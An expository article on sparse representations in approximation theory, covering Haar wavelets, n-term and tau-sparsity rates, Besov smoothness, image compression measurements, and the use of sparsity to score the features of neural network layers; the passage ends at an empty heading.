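# Sparsity of a function's representation as a measure of its simplicity, and its use in scoring neural network features

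## What is a sparse representation of a function?

A sparse representation of a function expresses it as a weighted sum of a few building blocks from a fixed set. The idea comes from approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well simple functions can approximate complicated ones. Engineers use it to compress images and remove noise from recordings. It also gives a way to measure simplicity. A function is simple if a few blocks approximate it closely, and complex if the error shrinks only slowly as more blocks are added. Campagne (2021), in *Notes and Comments on S. Mallat's Lectures at Collège de France (2021)*, traces the preference for sparse descriptions to Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should contain nothing unnecessary.

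*Function space analysis of deep learning representation layers* (Elisha and Dekel, 2017) applied the measure to neural networks. It proposed judging a network's learned features by the simplicity of the function that maps them to the correct answers. *Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) developed this proposal into a tool for examining a network layer by layer.

### Functions, errors and dictionaries

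A function assigns an output to every input. The brightness along one row of a photograph is a function of position, and the correct label of a photograph ("cat", "lorry") is a function of all its pixel values. Approximating a function f means replacing it with a function g that is easier to write down. The usual measure of the error is the mean-square error, which is the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs. On the interval from 0 to 1, this average is the integral ∫(f(x) − g(x))² dx. Its square root, the root-mean-square error, has the same units as f. Because the measure is an average, a large error on a very short stretch adds little to it, which matters for functions with jumps.

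A dictionary is a fixed set of functions φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … used as building blocks. An approximation is a weighted sum of them, c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …, and the weights are its coefficients. A basis is a dictionary without redundancy, in which every function can be written as such a sum in exactly one way. In a redundant dictionary, the same function can be written in many ways, some with far fewer terms than others. Mallat (2009), in *Sparse Representations*, compares this to natural language, where a richer vocabulary allows shorter sentences.

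The arithmetic is easiest in an orthonormal basis, where the integral of φᵢ² is 1 and the integral of φᵢφⱼ is 0 whenever i and j differ. The coefficient of φᵢ is then ∫f(x)φᵢ(x) dx, and the mean-square error of an approximation equals the sum of the squares of the coefficients it leaves out. The best approximation with n terms therefore keeps the n coefficients of largest absolute value, as DeVore (1998) shows in *Nonlinear approximation*, a survey of the field. This rule does not hold in general for redundant dictionaries, where finding the best few terms can take a great deal of computation.

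### The Haar wavelet

A wavelet is a building block localised in position and scale. Sine waves, the elements of the older Fourier basis, extend over the whole line, so describing a brief event such as one spoken word takes many of them. Alfréd Haar constructed the simplest wavelet in 1910. It equals 1 on the left half of the interval from 0 to 1 and −1 on the right half. For each scale j = 0, 1, 2, …, one divides the interval into 2^j equal pieces and places a copy of the wavelet on each piece, squeezed to fit and multiplied by 2^(j/2) so that the integral of its square stays 1. Together with the constant function 1, these wavelets form an orthonormal basis.

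Up to a scaling factor, a Haar coefficient is the mean of the function over the left half of a piece minus its mean over the right half, as Garrigós and Hernández explain in *Wavelet Approximation Methods in Image and Signal Compression*. If the function hardly changes over the piece, the two means are nearly equal and the coefficient is close to zero. If the function jumps inside the piece, the means differ, however small the piece is.

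### Terms fixed in advance, terms chosen for the function

Linear approximation uses the first n elements of a basis, in an order that doesn't depend on the function. An n-term approximation uses any n elements, chosen to suit the function. DeVore credits this idea to a 1907 paper by Schmidt. Mathematicians call it nonlinear because the sum of two n-term approximations can have as many as 2n terms, so the n-term approximations do not form a linear space.

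The function that is 0 to the left of x = 1/3 and 1 from there on has exactly one nonzero wavelet coefficient at each scale. At scale j, only one of the 2^j pieces contains the jump. The function is constant on the others, so their coefficients are zero. The jump always lies one third or two thirds of the way along its piece. In both cases, the integrals of the function over the two halves of the piece differ by 2^(−j)/3, and multiplying by the wavelet's height, 2^(j/2), gives a coefficient of absolute size 2^(−j/2)/3. At the first four scales, the absolute sizes are 0.333, 0.236, 0.167 and 0.118.

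Suppose we keep the constant and the ten largest wavelet terms, which are those at scales 0 to 9. The squares of the omitted coefficients add up to (2^(−10) + 2^(−11) + …)/9, or about 0.00022, so the root-mean-square error is about 0.015. If we had to choose the terms before knowing where the jump is, we would have to include every wavelet at those scales to reach the same error. That would take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 wavelets and the constant, and 1,013 of those wavelets would have coefficient zero.

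| Wavelets chosen for this function (plus the constant) | Root-mean-square error | Functions in a fixed list with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.059 | 64 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 256 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 1,024 |

Halving the error takes two more wavelets in the left-hand column and four times as many functions in the right-hand column. Sine waves taken in order of frequency do no better than the fixed list of wavelets. According to Garrigós and Hernández, the error for a function that is 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere falls like N^(−1/2) with N sine waves, so halving it also takes four times as many terms.

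The comparison doesn't count the bits needed to record which terms an n-term approximation uses. The positions of these terms have to be stored along with their coefficients, and Mallat notes that in image compression the positions take up most of the bits. For the jump, they take few bits, because each chosen piece is one half of the piece chosen at the previous scale, so one left-or-right bit per scale is enough.

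The advantage also appears without jumps or wavelets. Suppose the square root of x on the interval from 0 to 1 is approximated by a function that is constant on each of 100 intervals, and the error is the largest deviation anywhere. The best constant on an interval lies midway between the lowest and highest values there, so the error is half the rise. With 100 equal intervals, the error is largest on the first. The square root rises from 0 to 0.1 between 0 and 0.01, so the error there is 0.05. On the last interval the error is only about 0.0025, so the intervals at that end are much narrower than they need to be. DeVore instead divides the vertical axis evenly, which puts the breakpoints at (k/100)² for k = 0, 1, …, 100. The first interval then ends at 0.0001 and the last begins at 0.9801. The function rises by exactly 0.01 on each interval, so the maximum error drops to 0.005. Matching that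 error with equal intervals would take 10,000 of them.

The total variation of a function is the sum of all its rises and falls. Kahane proved in 1961 that any continuous function has total variation at most M if and only if, for every n, n constants with freely placed breakpoints can approximate it with a maximum error of at most M/(2n). The square root rises once, from 0 to 1, so its total variation is 1 and 100 pieces can approximate it with a maximum error of at most 0.005.

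On real data the gain can be smaller. Mallat takes a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels and keeps one sixteenth of its wavelet coefficients, about 4,100 of 65,536. Keeping those at the coarsest scales gives a squared error of 1.4% of the image's total squared size, while keeping the largest ones, wherever they occur, gives 0.5%. Edges in a photograph run along curves and textures fill whole regions, so a photograph has far more large coefficients at fine scales than the example with a single jump.

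### Decision trees and network layers

A decision tree, a standard prediction method in machine learning, also places breakpoints to suit the function. The algorithm starts from a sample of inputs with known outputs. It tries possible cuts of the input space, such as "is feature 3 above 0.4?", and predicts the mean output on each side. It keeps the cut with the smallest sum of squared errors, then repeats the process on each part until a stopping rule applies. The Haar basis corresponds to a tree whose cuts always fall at midpoints. DeVore's lecture *Wavelets and Approximation* shows a partition of this kind as a tree, with small intervals only where the function requires them. A decision tree can also put its cuts anywhere. Given enough samples of the function that jumps at 1/3, it cuts next to 1/3 and needs only one split, whereas the Haar expansion of the same function has infinitely many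 terms. The method that Elisha and Dekel proposed for networks uses wavelets built on decision trees.

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds an offset to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is max(a, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's features, and the full list of features for one input is the layer representation. In a network with a single hidden layer of m neurons, the output is a weighted sum of m functions of the form max(w·x + b, 0). Campagne points out that such a network also approximates a function with m building blocks, except that training shapes the blocks.

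Ben-Shaul and Dekel measure the sparsity of a different function, which maps an image's features at layer k to its correct label. They write the label as a list with a 1 in the place of the image's class and 0 everywhere else. They treat each training image's features and label as a sample of this function, and its values are known only at the training images. Each layer has its own function, since the features change from layer to layer while the labels stay the same.

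### Three meanings of "sparsity"

Research on neural networks uses the word "sparse" for three different counts.

| What is sparse | What one counts | What the count belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| A function's expansion | Dictionary elements needed to reach a given error | A function, relative to a dictionary |
| Activations | Neurons or features that are active | One input at one layer |
| Weights | Connections that are not zero | A network, or a classifier attached to it |

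The measure of simplicity from approximation theory concerns the sparsity of a function's expansion, which is different from the sparsity of a network's activations. Sparse activations are central to the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's representation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. They also appear in an older theory, multi-layer convolutional sparse coding, which interprets the passage of an input through a network as a search for a sparse code. Ben-Shaul and Dekel distinguish their method from that theory by arguing that sparsity should concern the map from features to labels. They observe that the same representation can be neatly clustered under one assignment of labels and badly mixed under another.

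*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) compares a sparse final layer, which has few nonzero weights, with an ordinary dense one, both applied to the features of the image classifier ResNet-50. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) also uses sparse weights. Its "sparse probe" is a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's features to test what one can read from them. The sparse probe's accuracy typically rose with k. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with the Sparsity Probe of Ben-Shaul and Dekel.

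A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features and exactly one is active for any input, so the activations are about as sparse as they can be. Suppose also that 500 of the features, picked at random, indicate the label "yes" and the other 500 indicate "no". A decision tree that tests one feature at a time needs 500 splits to compute the label from the features, and a linear classifier that adds up the "yes" features has 500 nonzero weights. If only feature 7 indicates "yes" instead, one split and one weight are enough, even though the activations are the same.

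A function can also have a sparse representation when the activations it depends on are dense. For example, all 1,000 features in a layer may be active for every input, while the label depends only on whether the first feature exceeds 0.5. The function from activations to label then has two constant pieces.

A function with few weights does not necessarily have a short expansion either. The ramp f(x) = x can be written with a single weight, yet all of its Haar coefficients are nonzero. The best ten wavelets leave a root-mean-square error of about 0.031 on the ramp, twice what ten leave on the jump at 1/3. A function with many weights can also have a short expansion. Suppose the label is "yes" whenever the average of 1,000 features exceeds 0.5. The weighted sum has 1,000 nonzero weights, but one slanted cut through the feature space separates the two labels. A dictionary that contains slanted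 cuts therefore represents the function with very few terms, while a tree restricted to one feature per cut would need an enormous number.

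## How does the speed of approximation measure complexity?

In an orthonormal basis, the sizes of a function's coefficients determine how fast its n-term error falls as n grows. Let γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … be the absolute values of the coefficients, sorted from largest to smallest, and let σₙ be the root-mean-square error of the best n-term approximation. That approximation keeps the n largest coefficients, so σₙ² is the sum of the squares of the rest.

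If the error of an n-term approximation to a function falls like n^(−α), the exponent α is the function's smoothness index. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as many terms. That is 16 times as many when α is 1/4, 4 times when α is 1/2 and twice when α is 1, so a higher index means a simpler function.

### From coefficients to error and back

DeVore shows that σₙ stays below a constant times n^(−α) exactly when γₖ stays below a constant times k^(−(α+1/2)).

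Suppose first that there is a constant M such that γₖ ≤ M·k^(−(α+1/2)) for every k. Then σₙ² is at most M² times the sum of k^(−(2α+1)) over all k greater than n. This sum is smaller than the integral of x^(−(2α+1)) from n to infinity, which equals n^(−2α)/(2α). Taking square roots gives σₙ ≤ M·n^(−α)/√(2α).

For the converse, suppose that σₙ ≤ M·n^(−α) for every n. The best n-term approximation omits the coefficients γₙ₊₁ to γ₂ₙ. These n coefficients are all at least γ₂ₙ, so n·γ₂ₙ² ≤ σₙ² ≤ M²·n^(−2α). Dividing by n and taking square roots gives γ₂ₙ ≤ M·n^(−(α+1/2)). Substituting k = 2n changes only the constant, and the same bound holds for odd k with a slightly larger constant.

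For example, the ramp f(x) = x has 2^j Haar coefficients at scale j, each of absolute size 2^(−3j/2)/4, and the coarser scales together have 2^j − 1 larger ones. The kth largest coefficient therefore falls like k^(−3/2), so α is 1. A function with a single jump at 1/3 has one nonzero coefficient per scale, each smaller than the last by a factor of √2. These coefficients fall faster than any power of k, so the error falls faster than n^(−α) for every α, which makes the jump simpler than the ramp when measured with Haar wavelets.

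Sorting the coefficients discards their positions in the basis. DeVore points out that moving a function's Fourier coefficients to other frequencies therefore leaves its n-term errors unchanged. By this measure, a single wave of very high frequency is as simple as a single slow one, although its derivatives are much larger. A fast n-term rate in the Fourier basis therefore doesn't imply smoothness in the ordinary sense.

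### Tau-sparsity

The τ-sparsity of a function condenses its list of coefficients into one number. For τ between 0 and 2, it is

N_τ = (|c₁|^τ + |c₂|^τ + |c₃|^τ + …)^(1/τ).

In an orthonormal basis, |cₖ| is the norm (the root-mean-square size) of the term cₖφₖ. The formula therefore also applies to building blocks of any height if it uses the norms of the terms instead of the coefficients.

A function with one coefficient equal to 1 has the same overall size as a function with 100 coefficients equal to 0.1, because the squares of the coefficients add up to 1 in both cases. With τ = 1, the first has τ-sparsity 1 and the second has 10. With τ = 1/2, the values are 1 and 1,000, so a smaller τ penalises having many terms more heavily. As τ approaches 0, the sum inside the brackets approaches the number of nonzero terms, as Ben-Shaul and Dekel note.

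The value of τ that matches an error rate of n^(−α) satisfies 1/τ = α + 1/2. A short argument in Chambolle, DeVore and colleagues (1998), in *Nonlinear Wavelet Image Processing*, shows where the relation comes from. Keep every coefficient of absolute size at least λ, and let n be the number kept. Each of these adds at least λ^τ to the sum of τ-th powers, so n·λ^τ ≤ N_τ^τ, which means that λ ≤ n^(−1/τ)·N_τ. Each omitted coefficient c is smaller than λ, so c² = |c|^(2−τ)·|c|^τ ≤ λ^(2−τ)·|c|^τ. The squares of the omitted coefficients therefore add up to at most λ^(2−τ)·N_τ^τ. Substituting the bound on λ gives a squared error of at most n^(−(2/τ−1))·N_τ². Since 2/τ − 1 = 2α, the result is

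σₙ ≤ n^(−α)·N_τ.

Image compression programs also use the procedure in this proof. They set a threshold and drop every coefficient below it, so they don't have to sort the whole list.

When α is above 1/2, τ is below 1 and N_τ no longer satisfies the triangle inequality, the rule that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Suppose two functions each have one nonzero coefficient, equal to 1, in different positions. With τ = 1/2, each has τ-sparsity 1, but their sum has τ-sparsity (1 + 1)² = 4. N_τ is still a quasi-norm, meaning that the inequality holds if the right-hand side is multiplied by a constant, here 2^(1/τ−1). The thresholding argument doesn't use the triangle inequality, so the error bound holds for every τ between 0 and 2. The failure also suits a measure of complexity, because the sum of two functions built from different terms needs more terms than either function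 alone.

τ-sparsity has a strong and a weak form. Strong τ-sparsity means that N_τ is finite. Weak τ-sparsity means that, for some M and every ε > 0, at most (M/ε)^τ coefficients are larger than ε in absolute value. This is the same as requiring γₖ ≤ M·k^(−1/τ), which is exactly the condition for an error of order n^(−α).

The strong form implies the weak one. The k largest coefficients contribute at least k·γₖ^τ to the sum of τ-th powers, so γₖ ≤ N_τ·k^(−1/τ). The converse is not quite true. If γₖ = k^(−1/τ), the τ-th powers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum is infinite, but the sum of powers is finite for any exponent larger than τ.

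The two forms therefore have the same threshold, the transition index τ*. It is the smallest value above which the τ-sparsity is finite, and the smoothness index is α = 1/τ* − 1/2. With Haar wavelets, τ* is 2/3 for the ramp and 0 for the single jump.

### Smoothness that allows jumps

The results so far hold in any orthonormal basis, but they do not describe which functions have rapidly falling coefficients. In a wavelet basis, these are the functions that are smooth in a sense that differences can measure. The first difference of a function f with step h is f(x + h) − f(x). Taking the difference again gives f(x + 2h) − 2f(x + h) + f(x), and taking it r times in total gives the r-th difference.

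The size of a difference depends on how we average it. The L_p size of a function g is (∫|g(x)|^p dx)^(1/p). With p = 2, this is the root-mean-square size. A smaller p gives less weight to large values that occur on a small part of the domain.

The modulus of smoothness ω_r(f, t)_p is the largest L_p size of the r-th difference over all steps of length at most t. Roughly, a function has Besov smoothness s in L_p if this modulus falls like t^s as t shrinks, for some r greater than s. The full definition of a Besov space includes a third parameter, q, and requires the integral of (t^(−s)·ω_r(f, t)_p)^q/t over all t > 0 to be finite. This parameter makes only fine distinctions between functions with the same s and p. Higher differences are necessary because the first difference of the ramp over a step h is h everywhere, which would cap its smoothness at 1, whereas its second difference is zero.

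For the jump at 1/3, the first difference with step h equals 1 on a stretch of length h and 0 elsewhere, so its L_p size is h^(1/p). The function has smoothness 1/2 in L_2, 1 in L_1 and 2 in L_(1/2), ignoring the finer distinctions that depend on q. The jump counts for less as p falls because it occupies so little of the interval. A Besov space can therefore contain functions with jumps and still require a high order of smoothness.

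### Besov smoothness and wavelet rates

DeVore, Jawerth and Popov (1992), in *Compression of wavelet decompositions*, proved that the rate of n-term wavelet approximation characterises Besov spaces. For mean-square error in d dimensions, an error that falls like n^(−α), with smoothness index α = s/d, corresponds to Besov smoothness s in L_τ, where 1/τ = s/d + 1/2. More precisely, if σₙ is the smallest error achievable with n terms, the sum of (n^(s/d)·σₙ)^τ/n over all n is finite if and only if the function belongs to the Besov space of smoothness s with p = q = τ.

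The proof relies on two inequalities. Here |f|_B is the size of f in the Besov space, ‖g‖ is the root-mean-square size of g, and C is a constant that does not depend on the function or on n.

- The Jackson inequality, or direct estimate, is σₙ(f) ≤ C·n^(−s/d)·|f|_B. A smooth function is easy to approximate.
- The Bernstein inequality is |g|_B ≤ C·n^(s/d)·‖g‖ for every g that is a sum of n wavelet terms. A short sum can be only so rough for its size.

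For mean-square error, the Jackson and Bernstein inequalities both hold because |f|_B and the τ-sparsity of the wavelet coefficients agree up to constant factors. The Jackson inequality is then the thresholding bound. The Bernstein inequality follows because, when g has n nonzero coefficients with a given sum of squares, their τ-sparsity is largest when they are all equal in magnitude. It is then n^(1/τ−1/2)·‖g‖, or n^α·‖g‖.

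The Bernstein inequality gives the inverse half of the theorem, that fast approximation implies smoothness. The proof uses the best approximations to f with 1, 2, 4, 8, … terms. The step from 2^m terms to 2^(m+1) adds 2^m new terms, whose combined size is at most the error before the step. By the Bernstein inequality, the added piece has Besov size at most C·2^(mα)·σ_(2^m). If the τ-th powers of these bounds have a finite sum, then f, which is the sum of all the pieces, has finite Besov size. Without this half, the wavelet rate could show that a function is rough, but not that it is smooth.

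The theorem requires wavelets with more than s orders of smoothness and more than s vanishing moments. A wavelet has r vanishing moments if its integral against every polynomial of degree below r is zero. The Haar wavelet has only one, and in one dimension it characterises Besov smoothness only for s below 1. For example, the ramp is infinitely smooth, but its Haar index is 1 because a piecewise constant function can approximate a slope only in steps. A wavelet with two vanishing moments gives the ramp zero coefficients away from the ends of the interval. For large s, the rule linking sorted coefficients to error still holds, but the Haar rate no longer measures smoothness.

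In one dimension, DeVore reports, piecewise polynomials with freely placed breakpoints and ratios of polynomials both lead to the same Besov spaces as wavelets, so the index depends less on the choice of a wavelet basis. This agreement does not extend easily to higher dimensions. DeVore's 1998 survey lists the problem as unsolved for piecewise polynomials on n freely chosen triangles in the plane. It describes an example, due to Jonathan Goodman, of two functions, one depending only on x and the other only on y. Triangles approximate each function with an error of order 1/n, but the sum of the two only with an error of order 1/√n. The functions with a given approximation rate therefore do not form a linear space, so no classical smoothness space can describe them.

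### Smoothness per dimension

The division by d in α = s/d comes from counting cubes. Cutting the unit cube in d dimensions into cubes of side 2^(−j) produces n = 2^(jd) pieces. If a function has smoothness s spread evenly over the domain, a simple approximation on each piece leaves an error of about 2^(−js), which equals n^(−s/d). When s is 1, halving the error takes twice as many pieces in one dimension, four times as many in two and 1,024 times as many in ten. A function of ten variables needs smoothness 10 to be approximated at the same rate as a function of one variable with smoothness 1.

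Linear approximation, which fixes its terms in advance, obeys a similar formula but requires a different kind of smoothness. Suppose the approximation uses all wavelets at scales coarser than K, so the number of terms n is about 2^(Kd). Chambolle and colleagues bound the error by multiplying each squared coefficient by 2^(2js), where j is the coefficient's scale. This weight is at least 2^(2Ks) for every omitted coefficient, so the squares of the omitted coefficients add up to at most 2^(−2Ks) times the weighted sum over all coefficients. Up to constant factors, the weighted sum is the squared Sobolev norm of order s. When s is a whole number, this norm is finite if the function and its derivatives up to order s have finite mean square. The error is then at most a constant times n^(−s/d).

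Linear and n-term approximation both have rate s/d, where s is the function's smoothness and d is the dimension, but s is measured in L_2 for linear approximation and in L_τ, with τ below 2, for n-term approximation. The function with a jump at 1/3 has L_2 smoothness 1/2, so its error with a fixed list of wavelets falls as n^(−1/2). Its L_τ smoothness grows without limit as τ falls, so choosing the wavelets to suit the function gives a faster rate. A sine wave is equally smooth everywhere, so it gains little from that choice.

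Chambolle and colleagues show that a bounded function in the plane with Besov smoothness s, measured in the matching L_τ, has Sobolev smoothness of at least s/(s + 1). This limits the gap between the two measures. They also say that edges in an image keep its Sobolev smoothness below 1/2 and its Besov smoothness below 1, which fits the formula, since s = 1 gives 1/2.

### A region with a smooth boundary

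In classification, the function of interest is 1 on the inputs that belong to a class and 0 on the rest. Suppose the class occupies a region with a smooth curved boundary inside the d-dimensional unit cube. The function is constant on every cube that the boundary misses, so only the cubes that meet the boundary have nonzero Haar coefficients.

The boundary of a disc of radius 0.4 centred in the unit square meets 204 of the 4,096 squares of side 1/64, and 412 of the 16,384 squares of side 1/128. Halving the side quadruples the number of squares but only roughly doubles the number that meet the boundary. In d dimensions, the boundary of a ball has dimension d − 1 and meets 2^(j(d−1)) of the 2^(jd) cubes of side 2^(−j), up to a constant factor.

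A Haar wavelet at scale j has height 2^(jd/2) and sits on a cube of volume 2^(−jd), so the coefficient of a function with values between 0 and 1 is at most 2^(−jd/2). Each cube carries 2^d − 1 such wavelets, a number that doesn't depend on the scale. The τ-th powers of the coefficients at scale j therefore add up to at most a constant times

2^(j(d−1)) · 2^(−jdτ/2) = 2^(j(d−1−dτ/2)).

Summed over all scales, this is a geometric series, and it is finite when τ is greater than 2(d − 1)/d. At fine scales, the boundary is nearly flat inside each cube. In a fixed fraction of the cubes it cuts deep enough to leave a coefficient close to the maximum size, so the sum is infinite for smaller τ. The transition index and the smoothness index are therefore

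τ* = 2(d − 1)/d and α = 1/τ* − 1/2 = 1/(2(d − 1)).

Ben-Shaul and Dekel prove the bound for the plane in Lemma 3.1. If a region inside the unit square has a smooth boundary and the tree always cuts at midpoints, the τ-sparsity is finite for every τ between 1 and 2, so τ* is at most 1.

Finite differences give the same α as before in every dimension d. A shift of length h changes the function only in a layer of thickness about h along the boundary, so the L_τ size of the difference is about h^(1/τ) and the smoothness is s = 1/τ. Combining this with 1/τ = s/d + 1/2 gives s = d/(2(d − 1)), and dividing by d gives α = 1/(2(d − 1)).

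With a fixed list of wavelets, the error comes from the boundary cubes at the finest scale K. Their total volume is about 2^(−K), so the root-mean-square error is about 2^(−K/2). The list contains about n = 2^(Kd) wavelets, so the error shrinks as n^(−1/(2d)).

| Dimension d | τ* | α, terms chosen for the function | Exponent, fixed list | Factor in terms to halve the error, chosen | Factor in terms to halve the error, fixed |
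|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.056 | 0.05 | 262,144 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.0051 | 0.005 | 4 × 10^59 | 1.6 × 10^60 |

In the plane, choosing the wavelets to suit the function doubles the exponent. In 100 dimensions it raises the exponent by only about 1%, because a 99-dimensional boundary passes through nearly as many cubes, on a logarithmic scale, as the whole space contains. The index also approaches zero as the dimension grows, even when the boundary is simple. For example, a sphere in 100 dimensions can be described by one equation, but its index is about 0.005.

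These figures apply to trees that split each cube in half in every direction at once. A tree with cuts chosen to fit the function can do far better on some regions. If the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, Ben-Shaul and Dekel's second lemma gives a tree whose τ-sparsity is finite for every τ above 0.

### Measuring the index of an image

Image compression made it possible to measure the rate of approximation on data. In *Image compression through wavelet transform coding*, DeVore, Jawerth and Lucier (1992) treated a picture as a function of position and related its smoothness in Besov spaces to how quickly the compression error falls as the compressed file grows. DeVore's survey credits them with assigning each image its own smoothness index.

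The procedure is simple. One compresses an image several times, each time with a different number N of nonzero wavelet coefficients, and plots the error against N on logarithmic axes. If the points lie close to a straight line, its slope is the exponent. An image has two dimensions, so the smoothness s is twice the exponent. (The image-compression papers write α for s.)

DeVore, Jawerth and Lucier, in *Data Compression Using Wavelets*, report results for four standard test images.

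| Image | Estimated smoothness s | Exponent in the error, s/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenna (a portrait) | 0.599 | 0.30 |
| F-16 flying over mountains | 0.597 | 0.30 |
| Bridge over a stream in a forest | 0.370 | 0.19 |
| Aerial view of an airport | 0.306 | 0.15 |

The points fitted straight lines closely, with correlations between −0.992 and −0.999. The order also agrees with what a viewer would conclude, since the forest and the airport are full of fine detail. These measurements used the mean absolute error, which the three mathematicians considered closer to human vision. With this error, the matching relation is 1/τ = s/2 + 1, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those for mean-square error.

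Chambolle and colleagues measured the speed of approximation, using mean-square error, for 24 photographs from a Kodak sample disc, each 2,048 by 3,072 pixels. They compressed each photograph to between about 150 and 1,000,000 nonzero coefficients. Their estimates of s ranged from 0.44 to 0.74, which corresponds to α between 0.22 and 0.37. These values of α are all below 1/2, the limit that a clean edge imposes in the plane.

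They also measured part of a scanned fingerprint, which has a great deal of structure but no real edges. Its estimated s was 1.61, so its α was 0.81, much higher than that of any photograph. The fingerprint is still hard to compress to a small file, because the error depends on the fitted line's constant as well as its slope. The error was about 24,505·N^(−0.81) grey levels for the fingerprint, compared with about 33·N^(−0.23) for one of the photographs. With 10,000 coefficients, these formulas give an error of about 14 grey levels for the fingerprint and 4 for the photograph. The fingerprint's error becomes smaller than the photograph's only beyond about 88,000 coefficients. The smoothness index describes how fast the error eventually falls as terms are added, but the constant can matter more at a given number of terms.

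A finite image also makes the exponent harder to measure, because the number of coefficients cannot grow indefinitely. The fingerprint had 512 by 512 pixels, so 262,144 coefficients reproduce it exactly, and any measured exponent is only a slope over some range. In the published errors, the slope is 0.54 between 8,262 and 17,215 coefficients but 1.61 between 111,957 and 162,159. The reported α of 0.81 is a compromise between the two. Chambolle and colleagues therefore recommend estimating smoothness at moderate numbers of coefficients. They also acknowledge that inferring Besov smoothness from an observed rate is only approximately correct.

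The estimates were still accurate enough to make useful predictions. Chambolle and colleagues added random noise to the 24 photographs, each at six sizes, and removed it by shrinking the wavelet coefficients towards zero. They used each photograph's fitted slope and constant, together with the noise level, to calculate how much to shrink the coefficients. In 106 of the 144 cases, the amount that minimised the error was within 10% of the calculated amount.

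## When does needing few terms make a function simple?

Any function needs only one term if the dictionary contains it. Candès and Donoho point out in *Curvelets* that every function f has an orthonormal basis whose first element is f divided by its norm. If the basis is chosen this way for each image, a photograph of a forest needs only one term, as does a blank page. The one-term description is useless because the definition of the basis contains all the information about the photograph.

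Fixing the dictionary before seeing the function doesn't remove the problem. For example, the step functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with finitely many steps and rational breakpoints and heights can be arranged in a single infinite list. For any target function and any accuracy, some function on the list is close enough, so this fixed dictionary approximates every function with one term. Grohs, Keiper and colleagues (2014), in *Cartoon Approximation with α-Curvelets*, add that a best approximation may not exist in such a dictionary, since there may always be a closer function further down the list.

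### Limiting the search

David Donoho's remedy is polynomial-depth search. The dictionary has a fixed order, and an n-term approximation may use only its first π(n) elements, where π is a polynomial chosen in advance. If π(n) = n³, a ten-term approximation chooses from the first 1,000 elements and a 100-term approximation from the first million. In the list of step functions, a good one-term match usually comes far too late in the order to be included. Because the order is part of the definition, Candès and Donoho treat two orderings of the same functions as different dictionaries.

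The limit on search depth also affects wavelets. Suppose the Haar basis is ordered from coarse scales to fine ones. A function that jumps at 1/3 needs one wavelet per scale, and that wavelet's position in the list roughly doubles from each scale to the next. Twenty wavelets chosen freely reach scale 19 and leave a root-mean-square error of about 0.0005. If they must come from the first 8,000 elements, only those up to scale 12 are available, and the error is about 0.005. In general, if n wavelets must come from the first n^k elements, the error falls like n^(−k/2) instead of faster than every power of n. A large enough k gives any desired exponent, so the function still counts as very simple.

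### From terms to bits

Polynomial depth limits the number of bits needed to identify the terms. Specifying one position among n^k candidates takes k·log₂ n bits, so n positions take kn·log₂ n bits. The coefficients also need rounding, since a real number can have infinitely many digits. Grohs, Keiper and colleagues first replace the chosen elements with orthonormal combinations of them, which stops rounding errors from amplifying one another. They then round the coefficients to multiples of n^(−(2α+1)) when the n-term error is of order n^(−α).

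Suppose n is 1,000, k is 3, α is 1/2 and the function has size at most 1. Each position takes about 30 bits. Each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, so rounding it to a multiple of one millionth leaves about two million possible values, and storing one takes 21 bits. The whole description takes about 51,000 bits. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.00003, while the approximation error is of order 0.03.

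The total number of bits, R, is at most a constant times n·log n. So if the error with n terms is of order n^(−α), the error with R bits is of order R^(−α), up to a power of log R. *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls n-term rates under this restriction "effective", and notes that without the restriction, specifying the chosen elements can take infinitely many bits.

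### The best exponent for a Besov class

Counting bits lets us compare wavelets with every other method of description. In the mid-1950s, Andrei Kolmogorov introduced a quantity now called metric entropy, which is defined for a class of functions and a tolerance ε. It is the base-2 logarithm of the length of the shortest list such that every function in the class lies within ε of some entry on the list. This is the number of bits needed to specify any function in the class to within ε.

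*Data Compression and Harmonic Analysis* (Donoho, Vetterli and colleagues, 1998) contrasts metric entropy with Claude Shannon's theory of compression. Shannon's theory concerns the average error over random signals, while metric entropy concerns the largest error over a class of functions, so a single function that is hard to compress can determine the result.

According to *Phase Transitions in Rate Distortion Theory and Deep Learning* (Grohs, Klotz and Voigtlaender, 2020), if functions of bounded Besov smoothness s in d dimensions are each encoded in R bits, the smallest achievable worst-case error falls with exponent s/d as R grows. Wavelet coding achieves this exponent, which is also the exponent at which the error of an n-term approximation falls as n grows.

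*Unconditional bases and bit-level compression* gives a general reason. A basis is unconditional for a class if, roughly, shrinking a function's coefficients or changing their signs never takes it out of the class, as with wavelets for Besov spaces. In such a basis, the sparsity of the coefficients determines roughly how fast the number of bits must grow as the allowed error ε shrinks. A simple coder that rounds the coefficients to evenly spaced values and records the lengths of runs comes close to the optimal growth exponent for the whole class. A particular function may still have a much shorter description in another dictionary.

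The theorem also requires s to be greater than d(1/p − 1/2) when p is below 2 and smoothness is measured in L_p. The Besov spaces that match n-term rates fail this condition because they have 1/τ = s/d + 1/2, which makes s exactly equal to d(1/τ − 1/2). A Haar wavelet of norm 1 has τ-sparsity 1 at every scale, so the class of functions with τ-sparsity at most 1 contains infinitely many such wavelets, each at distance √2 from all the others. No finite list can come within 0.5 of them all, so low τ-sparsity guarantees a short description only if there is also a limit on how fine the wavelets may be. Polynomial-depth search provides such a limit, and so does a little extra smoothness.

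### Typical functions

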